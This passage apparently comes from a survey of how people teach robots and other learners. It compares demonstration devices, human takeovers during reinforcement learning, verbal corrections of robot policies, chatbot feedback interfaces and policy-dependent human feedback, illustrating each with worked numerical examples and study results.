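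(s, a) ~ φₓ(π_H(s), ρ).

Here π_H is the policy the teacher has in mind, ρ describes how the environment responds to actions, and φₓ is the distortion the device introduces. The learner receives only the output of φₓ.

Suppose a teacher wants to move the gripper 10 cm to the left and stop. In kinesthetic teaching, the teacher pushes the arm until it gets there. With a VR controller, the gripper copies the displacement of the teacher's hand, so the teacher moves their hand left by a matching amount. A spacemouse sets the gripper's velocity, so at 5 cm per second the teacher has to hold the knob for two seconds. Letting go 0.2 seconds late carries the gripper 1 cm too far, and the recording then contains an overshoot and a correction that the teacher did not intend to teach.

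Li and colleagues compared these three devices on a robot arm with seven joints. The tasks were to open a drawer, pick up a glass and turn it upside down, and press the pump of a hand-sanitizer bottle. One demonstrator, who was new to all three devices and had practised equally with each, recorded 100 demonstrations of each task with each device, 900 in all. The researchers trained a separate policy on each set of 100, by imitation alone, and tested each policy 20 times. Half of the tests used situations outside the range of the demonstrations.

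Policies trained on kinesthetic data performed best on the drawer, by a wide margin, and on the glass, with 70% success. They did worse than policies trained on teleoperation data on the pump.

To explain the differences, the researchers measured two properties of the data. The first was the consistency of the actions. For each recorded action a, they found the K most similar robot positions in the dataset, averaged the actions taken there to get ā, and computed

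action variance = average of (a − ā)².

If four demonstrations pass through nearly the same point and each moves 1 cm to the right, the variance of their actions is zero. If two move 2 cm and the other two don't move, the average is still 1 cm, but every action differs from it by 1 cm and the variance is 1 cm². The consistent set is easier for a policy to learn from. The researchers also measured state diversity, which is how widely the recorded positions spread, because a robot trained on more positions is better prepared for wherever it ends up.

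Kinesthetic data was more consistent on the drawer and the glass, and teleoperated data was more diverse. Diversity is hard to interpret, though, because the measure doesn't distinguish useful variety from the effects of difficulty with the controls. Recruits who tried to turn the glass by teleoperation produced widely scattered trajectories, apparently because they were struggling.

Twelve computer science or engineering students, half of them experts in training robot policies, also tried the three devices. They needed less practice with kinesthetic teaching before they felt ready, and they found it less frustrating and less mentally demanding, but the most physically tiring. When Li and colleagues asked which device they would use to collect data on a large scale, most of the students chose teleoperation.

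The researchers therefore tried mixing a few kinesthetic demonstrations with a larger number from the VR controller. On the drawer and glass tasks, the best policies trained on the mixture beat single-device policies by 20% on average. The gain over purely kinesthetic data was much smaller for the glass, at 75% against 70%, or one extra success in 20 trials.

### Why the pump stayed up

Kinesthetic teaching did badly on the pump because the recording didn't capture the teacher's force. While a teacher moves the arm by hand, its motors only hold up its weight, so the software can record the arm's positions but there are no movement commands to save. Li and colleagues recovered the commands by having the robot replay the positions, which also gave them camera images without the teacher's hand in the way. Replay works well when the arm moves freely but fails against a pump, because the robot's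 controller pushes the gripper toward its target only in proportion to the distance between them.

Suppose the spring's stiffness is 220 newtons per metre. The top of the pump is 10 cm above the table, and pushing it down takes 11 newtons. The teacher presses it down to 8 cm, which the software records as the lowest position.

- On replay, the target is 8 cm. The gripper rests on the pump at 10 cm, so the gap is 2 cm and the force is 220 × 0.02 = 4.4 newtons. The pump doesn't move.
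- To hold the pump at 8 cm with 11 newtons, the target has to be 11/220 = 0.05 metres lower still, at 3 cm.

The teacher did nothing wrong. On a completely rigid surface, the recorded position would be the same whether the teacher pressed hard or barely touched it.

Li and colleagues had no force sensor. When a replay failed to push the pump down, they ran another that aimed past the recorded position in proportion to how far the first had fallen short. This worked, but the actions were jerky and inconsistent, and the policy had to learn from them.

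*DexForce* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem more cleanly by putting force sensors at the base of two fingers of a robot hand. It shifts each recorded position by the measured force divided by a stiffness, as in the example. Policies trained on the shifted positions succeeded in 76% of trials across six tasks, including opening an AirPods case and unscrewing a nut. Policies trained on the unshifted positions almost never succeeded. In the nut task, they unscrewed the nut in 23 of 30 trials but never gripped it to lift it off. The method is still limited, because a person can comfortably guide only one or two robot fingers at a time.

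### Matching the device to the task

*How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared kinesthetic teaching with a joystick and with hand gestures. In the gesture system, the robot follows the teacher's hand while it is closed, and the teacher can open the hand to reposition it without moving the robot. Eight people taught three tasks on an electronics test board: dropping a peg into a bowl, touching a measurement point with a probe, and wrapping a cable around a fixture. They recorded 168 demonstrations, and the robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times.

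| | Kinesthetic | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg: successful replays | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Peg: average demonstration | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
| Probe: successful replays | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Probe: average demonstration | 19.5 s | 39.2 s | 41.6 s |
| Cable: successful replays | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| Cable: average demonstration | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |

Kinesthetic teaching was always the fastest, but the joystick did best on the peg task, which needs little more than a straight descent from above. The joystick lost its advantage when people had to turn the gripper as well as move it, because they had to break the motion into separate commands and remember which button did what. Participants rated mental demand on a scale from 1 to 7, giving kinesthetic teaching 1.71, the joystick 3.86 and gestures 3.71. The joystick was the least physically demanding.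 All eight participants named kinesthetic teaching as the easiest, though two preferred gestures for future use.

With only eight participants, the small gaps in replay success on the probe and cable mean little. The study also tested only whether the robot could repeat a recording under the same conditions the teacher recorded it in, which is much easier than learning a policy that works in new conditions. A hesitant, roundabout demonstration may replay perfectly and still make poor training data.

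Even in kinesthetic teaching, people can misjudge the robot's body. Vanc and colleagues found that a user can guide the gripper to the right place but leave the rest of the arm in a posture that makes the next movement difficult. The most successful demonstrators seemed to plan the whole task before touching the robot, and repeat demonstrations were usually more direct and reliable. Displays that guide demonstrators are meant to speed up that improvement.

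The difference between controlling a robot's position and controlling its velocity shows up in fast movements. In *Static Is Not Enough*, Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026) had 25 people use a VR controller, which controls position, and a spacemouse, which controls velocity. Success rates did not differ significantly on two slow tasks. When people had to flip an object in a pan, they succeeded in 31.2% of attempts with the VR controller and in none with the spacemouse. A flip needs a sudden flick of the wrist, which the VR controller passes on to the robot but the spacemouse smooths into steady motion. On the other fast task, pulling a sheet of paper from under a bottle, people succeeded in 50.9% of attempts with the VR controller and 33.3% with the spacemouse.

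Everyone used the VR controller first, so fatigue may have lowered the spacemouse scores and practice may have raised them. Neither seems likely to explain why every flip failed. That failure matters for reinforcement learning because HIL-SERL's robot also failed every flip when it had no demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, imitation alone reached 46%, and reinforcement learning reached 100%. So the demonstrations don't have to be polished, but the robot may never start learning if the teacher's device makes success impossible.

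The ranking of devices varies between studies. Zhou and colleagues' participants overwhelmingly preferred the VR controller, while most of Li and colleagues' participants found VR demanding and frustrating, partly because they kept having to reset the controller's reference position when turning the gripper. In *TeleDex* (2026), people steering a simulated robot produced successful demonstrations faster with a phone than with a spacemouse or keyboard, although they had used those devices before and had never used a phone this way. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (Maric, Zoric and colleagues, 2024), 24 people demonstrated a simple drawing, for which the robot only needed the path of a pen tip. Tracing the drawing with a hand-held virtual marker was on average eight times faster than kinesthetic teaching, which meant dragging a robot arm through it, and involved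 half the workload.

### Keyframes and continuous recordings

A kinesthetic teacher can also choose how much of the movement to record. In continuous teaching, the software stores the whole path, including its speed, pauses and wobbles. In keyframe teaching, the teacher moves the arm to an important pose, saves it, and goes on to the next. The robot later computes its own path between the saved poses.

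Four keyframes might be enough for the peg: above the peg, around it, lifted clear of the board, and over the bowl. Any hesitation between keyframes is left out of the data. Continuous recording is better for wrapping a cable, where the path between poses is part of the task, and for flipping an object in a pan, where speed matters too.

With keyframes, the teacher has to know how the robot will move between the saved poses. Suppose the teacher lifts the arm over a cup but saves only the start and end poses. The robot then moves in a straight line between them and knocks the cup over. A person watching the demonstration would have understood that the arm had to go over the cup. The teacher can fix this with one more keyframe, but may not discover that it is missing until the robot has tried the movement.

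### Taking over while the learner works

Demonstrations mostly cover the situations that a competent teacher gets into, but a learner makes different mistakes and so gets into different situations. If a cloned policy has a 1% chance at each step of reaching a situation that no demonstration covers, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. It then has nothing to copy, and one error tends to lead to another.

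The standard remedy is to collect the teacher's advice in the situations that the learner reaches. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the DAgger algorithm. In its basic form, the learner acts, and the teacher labels the states it visited with the correct actions. A later version, HG-DAgger, lets the teacher take control whenever the learner seems to be in trouble. Another, ThriftyDAgger, has the software decide when to hand over control, based on how unfamiliar and risky the situation is.

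Labelling requires no prediction, because the learner has already reached the state. But naming the right movement for a paused robot is awkward, because the teacher can't feel or see the result. Taking over is more natural and can prevent damage, but the teacher has to predict what the learner is about to do in order to grab the joystick before, for example, a robot arm hits a glass jar.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, turned this forecast into a formula. Let a be the action the teacher would take, π̂ the teacher's mental model of the robot's policy, and c the effort of stepping in. The probability of an intervention is

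Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c ), with a′ drawn from π̂.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The teacher is likely to step in when their own action seems much better than the one they expect from the robot.

Suppose passing the jar safely is worth 1, breaking it is worth −3, and c is 1. The actual robot would break the jar half the time.

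| The teacher's belief | Expected value of the robot's action | Chance of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks the jar half the time | −1 | 84% |
| It breaks the jar one time in ten | 0.6 | 27% |

Both teachers know exactly how to move the arm past the jar and are watching the same robot, but the optimistic one will usually let it crash.

MILE also treats the absence of an intervention as evidence that the robot's behaviour was good enough. It learns the policy and the teacher's mental model together, using moments when the teacher intervenes and moments when the teacher does not. With interventions from 15 episodes, it matched or beat five other methods on four simulated tasks. However, the simulated teachers formed their expectations by imitating the robot's actual behaviour, so their forecasts were realistic. A human teacher who overestimates the robot would not intervene when it makes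 mistakes.

HIL-SERL combines takeovers with reinforcement learning. The teacher watches the robot practise and can take control with a spacemouse at any step. The software adds the teacher's steps to the store of demonstrations. It draws half of each training batch from this store, so the teacher's steps come up often. The robot succeeded in every test trial on tasks that included seating a memory card and fitting a timing belt, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. Imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7%, although in most tasks it was given a comparable number of demonstrations and corrections.

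Corrections helped more than extra demonstrations on some tasks and did not help on others. Luo and colleagues removed the corrections and supplied 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on a task where two arms assembled a car dashboard together. It stayed at 100% on the pan flip, which is over too quickly for anyone to step in usefully.

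Teachers can also do harm by helping too much. Luo and colleagues advise them to make specific corrections and otherwise leave the robot to explore. They warn against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the algorithm's value estimates. Suppose the robot keeps arriving at the slot with the card tilted, and each time the teacher straightens it and pushes it in. Because tilted cards lead to success in the data, the algorithm learns to rate a tilted card as a good position, though the robot alone would fail from there. A teacher who doesn't know how the algorithm assigns value would have no reason to think that finishing the job was bad teaching.

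*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) identifies a similar credit assignment problem. If the software treats every step of a rescued attempt alike, it gives some of the credit for the attempt's success to the mistakes that made the rescue necessary.

Other systems learn more from when the teacher takes over than from the movements that follow. According to Lin and colleagues, RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. The teacher then has to intervene at the right time but doesn't have to make a good correction. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing to adjust the reward and uses the teacher's movements as examples for the policy. But the timing depends on what the teacher expects to happen. A nervous teacher who grabs the controls whenever the arm comes near a jar will punish safe approaches along with dangerous ones.

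Corrections can also be poor, especially with complicated robots. Amin and colleagues' software marks every corrective action as good, which they call reasonable if experts always correct well. They concede that taking over is disruptive, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. They rely on corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and on practice for the rest. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, treats interventions as a mixture of good and bad. It cites an earlier finding that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make a robot hand jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions to guide the policy's updates rather than as examples to copy.

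Some interfaces can let the teacher correct the robot without taking over control. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes CR-DAgger, which lets the teacher nudge the robot while its policy keeps running, and learns from the nudges. The policy can also keep running while the teacher gives spoken corrections.

All of this takes a lot of a skilled person's time. In tests by Lin and colleagues on five tasks, including folding a towel and wiping a whiteboard, a person controlled the robot for 54% of HIL-SERL's training steps. Several groups have started to automate the help. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained model to detect when the robot isn't making progress and steer it back to a promising state, which cut human interventions by 57%. But that model stays fixed while the robot improves, and help that suits a beginner can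 hold back a more competent learner.

UniIntervene++ is designed to adjust the help a robot gets as it learns. A scheduler chooses among the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back to a successful demonstration, and a task-specific program. It incurs a small penalty for choosing the controller or the program. Because constant help would hide what the robot can do alone, the scheduler also withdraws all help at intervals and measures how far the robot gets. These unassisted periods grow longer after the robot does well several times in a row and shorter if it strays or has to be stopped. A human teacher could also withdraw help at intervals to check what the learner can do alone.

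Human control fell to 0.77% of training steps, and average success was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. The robot still received help for 56% of its training steps, nearly all of it automatic. In the ring-moving task, its own policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%. When Lin and colleagues removed the task-specific program, success on both tasks they tested fell to zero. They kept the unassisted tests in every version that used the scheduler, so the tests' contribution is unknown.

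## Telling the learner in words

A teacher with a joystick can steer a robot arm around a glass jar but can't explain why. The recorded movement doesn't show whether the robot should avoid glass, jars or that corner of the table. The teacher can use words to give the goal ("clear the table"), the reason ("glass breaks"), an exception ("the plastic jar can go in with the pans") and a fact the robot's cameras can't detect ("the pantry is behind the blue door"). A button press can't convey any of this, and a demonstration covers only one case at a time.

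Before a reinforcement learner can use a teacher's sentence, software has to turn it into a reward, an action or an input to the policy, and this conversion can lose part of the meaning.

### Kinds of remark

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) imagine a household robot that has to learn where its owner wants it to charge. The owner could make several kinds of remark.

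- An evaluation, such as "great job", judges what the robot has just done.
- An instruction, such as "go to the living room", names an action for it to take.
- A correction, such as "you should have gone to the living room", names the action it should have taken.
- A description, such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", states what the owner values and leaves the robot to work out what to do.

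To see which kinds of feedback people use, the researchers had 104 pairs play a game. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer an on-screen robot and collect coloured shapes without knowing what they were worth. The teacher, who could see the values, then wrote whatever they liked to the learner. Evaluations appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34%, and instructions or corrections in 6%. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved. Naming the valuable shapes was easier than spelling out the best route. Software that accepted only commands could not have used the feedback from 94% of the rounds.

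### From a sentence to a change in behaviour

Sumers and colleagues mapped these remarks to a reward function. They assumed that the reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, w · φ, and that only the teacher knows the weights w. For each remark, the software extracts a sentiment score ζ and a vector f that marks the features the remark is about. It then adjusts its estimate of w to bring f · w closer to ζ. The vector f holds the features of what the learner just did if the remark is praise such as "great job", the features of the action the teacher named if it is a correction, and the features the teacher mentioned if it is a description. The researchers built two programs on this principle and trained a neural network on the players' conversations. All three learned from live teachers, and one program, which made extra assumptions about what teachers usually imply, performed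 almost as well as human learners.

Another method turns the teacher's sentence into a corrected action and stores it as training data. In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the teacher stops the robot and types what it should have done. The software, OLAF, assumes the mistake happened shortly before the stop, since people take a second or two to notice one. It gives a language model the robot's position, the correction and a list of simple movements, and the model picks the movement that fits best. OLAF overwrites the robot's actions in that short window with the chosen movement and retrains the policy by imitation. Verbal corrections alone improved success rates by 17.8% on average.

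The same sentence can have different results on these two routes. Suppose the household robot reaches a junction in the hall, turns right and recharges in the kitchen. Its owner says, "You should have gone to the living room." The living room has a carpet and the kitchen doesn't.

- Reward function. The correction points to an option with two features, "living room" and "carpet". Suppose both weights start at 0 with a variance of 1, the sentiment score is +3, and its noise also has a variance of 1. Each weight then rises by 3/(2 + 1) = 1.
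- Stored action. The software replaces "turn right" at the junction with "turn left" and retrains the policy.

The next day, both versions of the robot charge in the living room. The day after, someone shuts the living-room door. The first robot compares the remaining rooms and chooses a carpeted bedroom, worth 1, over the kitchen, worth 0. The second turns left and stops at the door, because its training data contains no information about why turning left was better. But the first robot may also be wrong, since its owner never mentioned carpets. The description "I like you to charge in the living room" covers only one feature, so it would have raised the living-room weight to 3/(1 + 1) = 1.5 and kept the carpet weight at 0.

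Words can also be a direct input to the policy. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. *π0.7* (2026) describes a successor to the network that practised making espresso. The new network's prompt can name the task, the current step, a target speed and a quality score from 1 to 5. The training data included poor attempts labelled as such, so prompting for quality 5 produces better behaviour. A supervisor can also coach the robot one step at a time through tasks missing from its training data, such as toasting a bagel. This coaching changes what the robot does next without updating its weights.

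In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), Luo, Liu and colleagues trained a model on answers paired with comments about them, then had it generate answers to match positive comments. This resembles training a robot on actions labelled "positive" and "negative", except that each label is a full comment. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks training methods by how much of the feedback they keep, from methods that use full critiques down to preference methods that reduce a judgement to one number.

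Finally, a language model can write the reward as a short program. For the charging robot, the program might add 1 point whenever the robot is docked and its map places it in the living room. A programmer can read the program and spot a mistake, which is much harder with a neural network. But the program can use only quantities that the robot's software already tracks. "Stay away from the baby while she's asleep" needs a variable for whether the baby is asleep. The language model also has to invent numbers that the teacher never gave, such as how many points to subtract for a rough movement when the teacher says "gently". ELEMENTAL takes such numbers from demonstrations instead.

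### When to instruct and when to describe

An instruction is most useful when the teacher knows exactly what situation the learner faces. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when a description becomes the better choice. In their example, a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's value is the sum of two features. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a solid colour 0 and stripes −1. A tourist visits H patches of three different mushrooms and picks one from each, but the guide can see only the first patch. The average value of a piece of advice is

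U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future.

Suppose the first patch holds three red mushrooms: one spotted, one solid and one striped. A tourist told "Take the spotted red one" earns 1 point there, but only 0.25 on average in later patches, because two-thirds of them have no spotted red mushroom and the tourist has to pick at random. "Green is worth 2" doesn't help in the first patch, where a random pick earns 0 on average. In later patches, a tourist who takes a green mushroom whenever there is one and otherwise picks at random earns about 1.29.

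| Patches to visit | "Take the spotted red one" | "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.96 |

Ninety-nine people then played the guide, each advising 28 tourists by choosing an instruction or a description from menus. They knew whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches, but never saw the results of their advice. They favoured instructions for tourists with a single patch to visit and descriptions for the others, and all but three people used both.

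A learner can exploit this habit. A teacher who gives an instruction was probably thinking about the present case, so the learner should generalise from it cautiously. A description suggests that the teacher expects the learner to act alone. A simulated learner that made these inferences earned an average of 0.94 per future patch from the participants' advice, compared with 0.79 for one that took the advice literally. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) uses the related idea that a speaker chooses an utterance both to prompt the right action and to describe a preference.

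The menus made the problem easier than usual. The guide and the tourist could see the same colours and patterns, and both knew exactly what each word meant.

### Showing against telling

When teacher and learner see different things, language can lose its advantage over demonstration. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested this with pairs of people in another collecting game. The learner saw objects that differed in colour, shape and fill, and the teacher also saw which were good. After each round, the teacher either sent messages or played the same round while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to say which of the eight possible types of object were good.

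In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, the rules ranged from simple ones like "blue is good" to combinations of several features, like "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Learners understood the rule better when their teachers used language, and the advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. Those who watched demonstrations tended to infer a rule that was too simple. For example, if a teacher collects mostly triangles, the learner may conclude that every triangle is good.

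In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, the researchers hid the colours, shapes and fills from half of the teachers, who could still see which objects were good. Teachers in this half who wrote messages had to describe positions instead, as in "top left the top 2 are negative", which is no use in the next round. Their learners did much worse. The demonstrators were largely unaffected, because most of them played for the highest score, which they could do without knowing what the learner saw.

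In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) ran an earlier version of the game with 164 pairs and reported the effect in points.

| Average final score | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played with no teacher also scored 59, so the messages from teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes did not raise scores on average. Some of the missing information would have been easy to get by asking, but the messages went only one way.

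The learners in these games were people, who are good at guessing why someone did something. A robot that copies movements may learn less from a demonstration. But the difficulty with language applies to robots too. To say "be careful with the crystal", a teacher has to know whether the robot can tell crystal from plastic.

### Correcting a robot with one sentence

VLAs already take instructions in ordinary language, so correcting them the same way seems natural. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) studied what a single sentence can fix in a VLA without changing its weights. They first sorted the failures of two VLAs on 90 simulated tasks.

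In about half of the instructions that led to failures, the robot misread the request. Asked for "the middle bowl", it took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row on the table. In just under a quarter, it picked the wrong object for other reasons, such as taking a can when asked for the milk. In a similar share, it reached the right object but moved too far, not far enough or with the wrong force. In the remaining few, it finished the first step of a longer task and abandoned the rest.

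The team's correction method handles only errors of distance and force. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds the extra movement to the robot's own.

The researchers moved the base of a real robot arm so that the arm kept missing its grasp. One correction for each failing set of ten trials raised success from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two tests with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 with a new object. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at zero. In simulation, corrections fixed 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 under new instructions. These simulated figures overstate the benefit because the researchers retried only failed attempts. When they applied one correction to all 50 attempts at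 a microwave task, it fixed five of the nine failures but caused eight of the 41 successful attempts to fail.

The method also doesn't teach the robot anything. The software replays the extra movement with no record of why it was needed, so if someone moved the base back, the robot would still make the adjustment. OLAF handles this better because it stores each corrected action together with what the robot observed. Liu and colleagues point out that "move to the left" is good advice only when the goal is on the left.

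Misread requests are harder for a teacher to handle, partly because the robot can seem to understand. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four robot policies that succeeded in at least 98% of trials on a set of simulated tasks. When the researchers kept each scene the same but asked for a different object, in plain view and within reach, the policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in at most 13%. Two of the policies behaved similarly on real robots.

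Robot training data often pairs a scene with the same task repeatedly, so a policy can learn to infer the task from the scene alone. A teacher who says "pick up the milk" and sees the robot do it therefore can't tell whether the words mattered. Asking for something else in the same scene is a better test. When researchers gave a robot a new request, it had little influence on the robot's movements. The request had reached the network, since the researchers could accurately read the requested object from its internal activity.

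Even when a robot responds to words, some phrasings work better than others. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) trains a separate model to reword instructions so that a fixed VLA succeeds more often. The most effective wording depends on the robot, and a teacher has no obvious way to know it in advance.

Few of these results come from people talking to a robot. OLAF's teacher typed the corrections, and Kwon and colleagues wrote theirs themselves. *Premover* (Park, Jeong and Gong, 2026) did use live speech. Its robot starts to move before the person finishes speaking, which cut the average task time from 60.5 to 49.7 seconds. But people were giving instructions, which they can plan, whereas to correct a moving arm aloud they have to speak quickly enough to keep up with it.

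### What people would tell a robot if they could

All of these systems limit what a teacher can say. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked people how they would teach without such limits. They showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning by reinforcement. One was a cleaning robot that crossed a grid of tiles, picking up dirt and avoiding vases. The other was an arm that pushed a box of medication across a table towards a patient. Each person watched the early, middle and late stages of each robot's training, and after each video described how they would help the robot learn better. The 204 answers contained five kinds of signal.

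- Evaluative feedback, such as "give positive feedback when the robot orients towards the mess".
- Corrective advice, such as slowing the arm down or removing its sideways movements.
- Demonstration, such as "position the robot behind the bottle of pills and shove it backwards".
- Information, such as "provide a map with dirty area and furniture".
- Withholding, which means deliberately leaving the robot alone.

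Besides praising the robot, participants wanted to tell it where the vases were, what the medication was and what it was supposed to achieve. Hilpert and colleagues infer that people assume a robot has an internal model of the world that can absorb such facts. The cleaning robot had no such model. It was a Q-learner like Sophie, the virtual cook, and stored only action values. Someone would have to translate a map of the vases into a form it could use, for instance by lowering the starting value of every move towards a vase. Some participants proposed changing the robot or the task instead, by adding sensors or removing some of the vases.

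The study records what people said they would do, but nobody taught a robot, so it doesn't show what works. The open question also invited wishes that people might drop once they had to type out a map. One researcher did most of the coding, though colleagues reviewed it. Still, the answers suggest that an interface with only a reward button would leave out much of what these people wanted to say.

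### Replies that sound like understanding

A chatbot accepts any kind of remark and answers fluently, so its users can easily believe it has understood them. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback.

- Common ground. The chatbot drifts away from the goal, and users restart the conversation or give up.
- Verifiability. Checking an answer takes so much effort that users skip it.
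- Communication. Users struggle to explain what is wrong, and the chatbot rarely asks.
- Informativeness. The chatbot does too much or too little, and users reply with something as thin as "try again".

One participant complained that the chatbot "apologized but repeats the same answer". Another said that with a person, "you can see they're confused". A colleague who apologizes has usually understood the mistake and will do something different, but a chatbot can apologize whether or not its next answer will change, so its apology may mislead the user about whether it has understood. Many participants responded by rewording the request, starting again or doing the job themselves. Feedback is also rare outside the laboratory. An analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, cited by Sharma and colleagues, found feedback in fewer than 4%.

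The team then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface designed to lower these barriers. Users can highlight a passage and attach a comment, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel in which the model asks questions about vague feedback. Twenty people completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT.

| Users' feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
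| Said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length, in characters | 242 | 585 |

The difference in clarity could have been due to chance. People still wrote things like "Need one more version", although they felt that the new interface helped them express themselves. Their ratings of the finished text and of their own productivity barely changed, and nine of the 20 felt that they still carried the burden of giving the right feedback. The interface drew out more specific comments, but the study doesn't show that those comments led to better writing. FeedbackGPT also ran on GPT-4o, and newer models may lose track of a goal less often.

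FeedbackGPT has a button that asks the model to explain how it interpreted the user's feedback. This could expose a misunderstanding, but the same model writes the explanation and the apologies, and the explanation may be just as fluent when it is wrong. The side-by-side view is a safer check, because the user can see whether the text has changed as they asked.

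## Why the right feedback depends on what the learner already does

Praise can mean that an action was good, or only that it was better than usual. A piano teacher may applaud a beginner for playing a piece with three wrong notes and frown at an advanced pupil for the same performance. Such feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that the response to the same action in the same situation changes with the learner's current behaviour. TAMER, which learns to predict the teacher's approval of each action, works best if an action in a given situation always earns the same score. A teacher who scores actions against the learner's usual behaviour breaks that assumption, and also has to know what the usual behaviour is.

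### Three dogs, one step

MacGlashan and colleagues used their virtual dog to test whether people give feedback this way. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them examples of how a "bad", an "alright" and a "good" dog behaved. After every step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels included scolding and a mild electric shock on one side, praise and treats on the other, and "do nothing" at zero.

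Each dog walked to the goal three times, following a script that ignored the feedback. On the first two walks, the bad dog went straight through the flower beds, the alright dog took the long detour to the left, and the good dog took the shortest clean route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour to the left. The researchers compared the scores for the first step of that walk, which was the same action on the same tile in all three groups.

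We can calculate the advantage of stepping left for each dog from the point values used earlier for this grid (−4 for the flower beds, 12 for the left route and 14 for the right).

| Dog's earlier walks | Advantage of the step left | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +16 | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −2 | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it improved on the dog's past behaviour and to punish it otherwise. The bad dog's scores differed significantly from those of each of the other two. Earlier studies had found that teachers give less feedback as training goes on, but that could be because they get tired. Tiredness can't easily explain why the same step earned praise in one group and punishment in another. Ho, Cushman and colleagues likewise argue in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*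 that how people reward and punish depends on what they expect of the learner.

Advantage doesn't fully explain the results. It predicts a neutral response to the alright dog, but that dog received the harshest scores. The difference between its scores and the good dog's could have been due to chance. Perhaps participants were annoyed that the alright dog had taken the same detour three times despite their feedback. They may also have been comparing the step with the best route as well as with the dog's habits. The experiment covers one step on one small grid, and the researchers don't report how many people took part. They also told participants how good the dog was, so the results don't show how well people would have judged this for themselves.

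A similar effect appears when people correct a robot by hand. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it made 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm onto a different path at any time. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half the participants and 75% for the rest.

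| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to trust the good robot and leave it alone. Under MILE's formula for interventions, too, a teacher with a higher opinion of the robot should step in less. Wang and colleagues suggest that people instead held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness is a less likely explanation. The poor robot needed three times as many corrections, but people missed more of them in the first half of the session than in the second. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only ten people in each combination of skill and movement style. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed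 paths.

### How advantage produces three teaching strategies

Suppose a learner can take one of three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10 points. It takes the best action with probability p and otherwise takes the worst, very rarely trying the middle one. Its average result is 10p, and the advantage of each action is its value minus 10p.

| Chance of taking the best action | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
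|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 0% | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| 25% | −2.5 | +2.5 | +7.5 |
| 50% | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| 75% | −7.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Nearly 100% | −10 | −5 | 0 |

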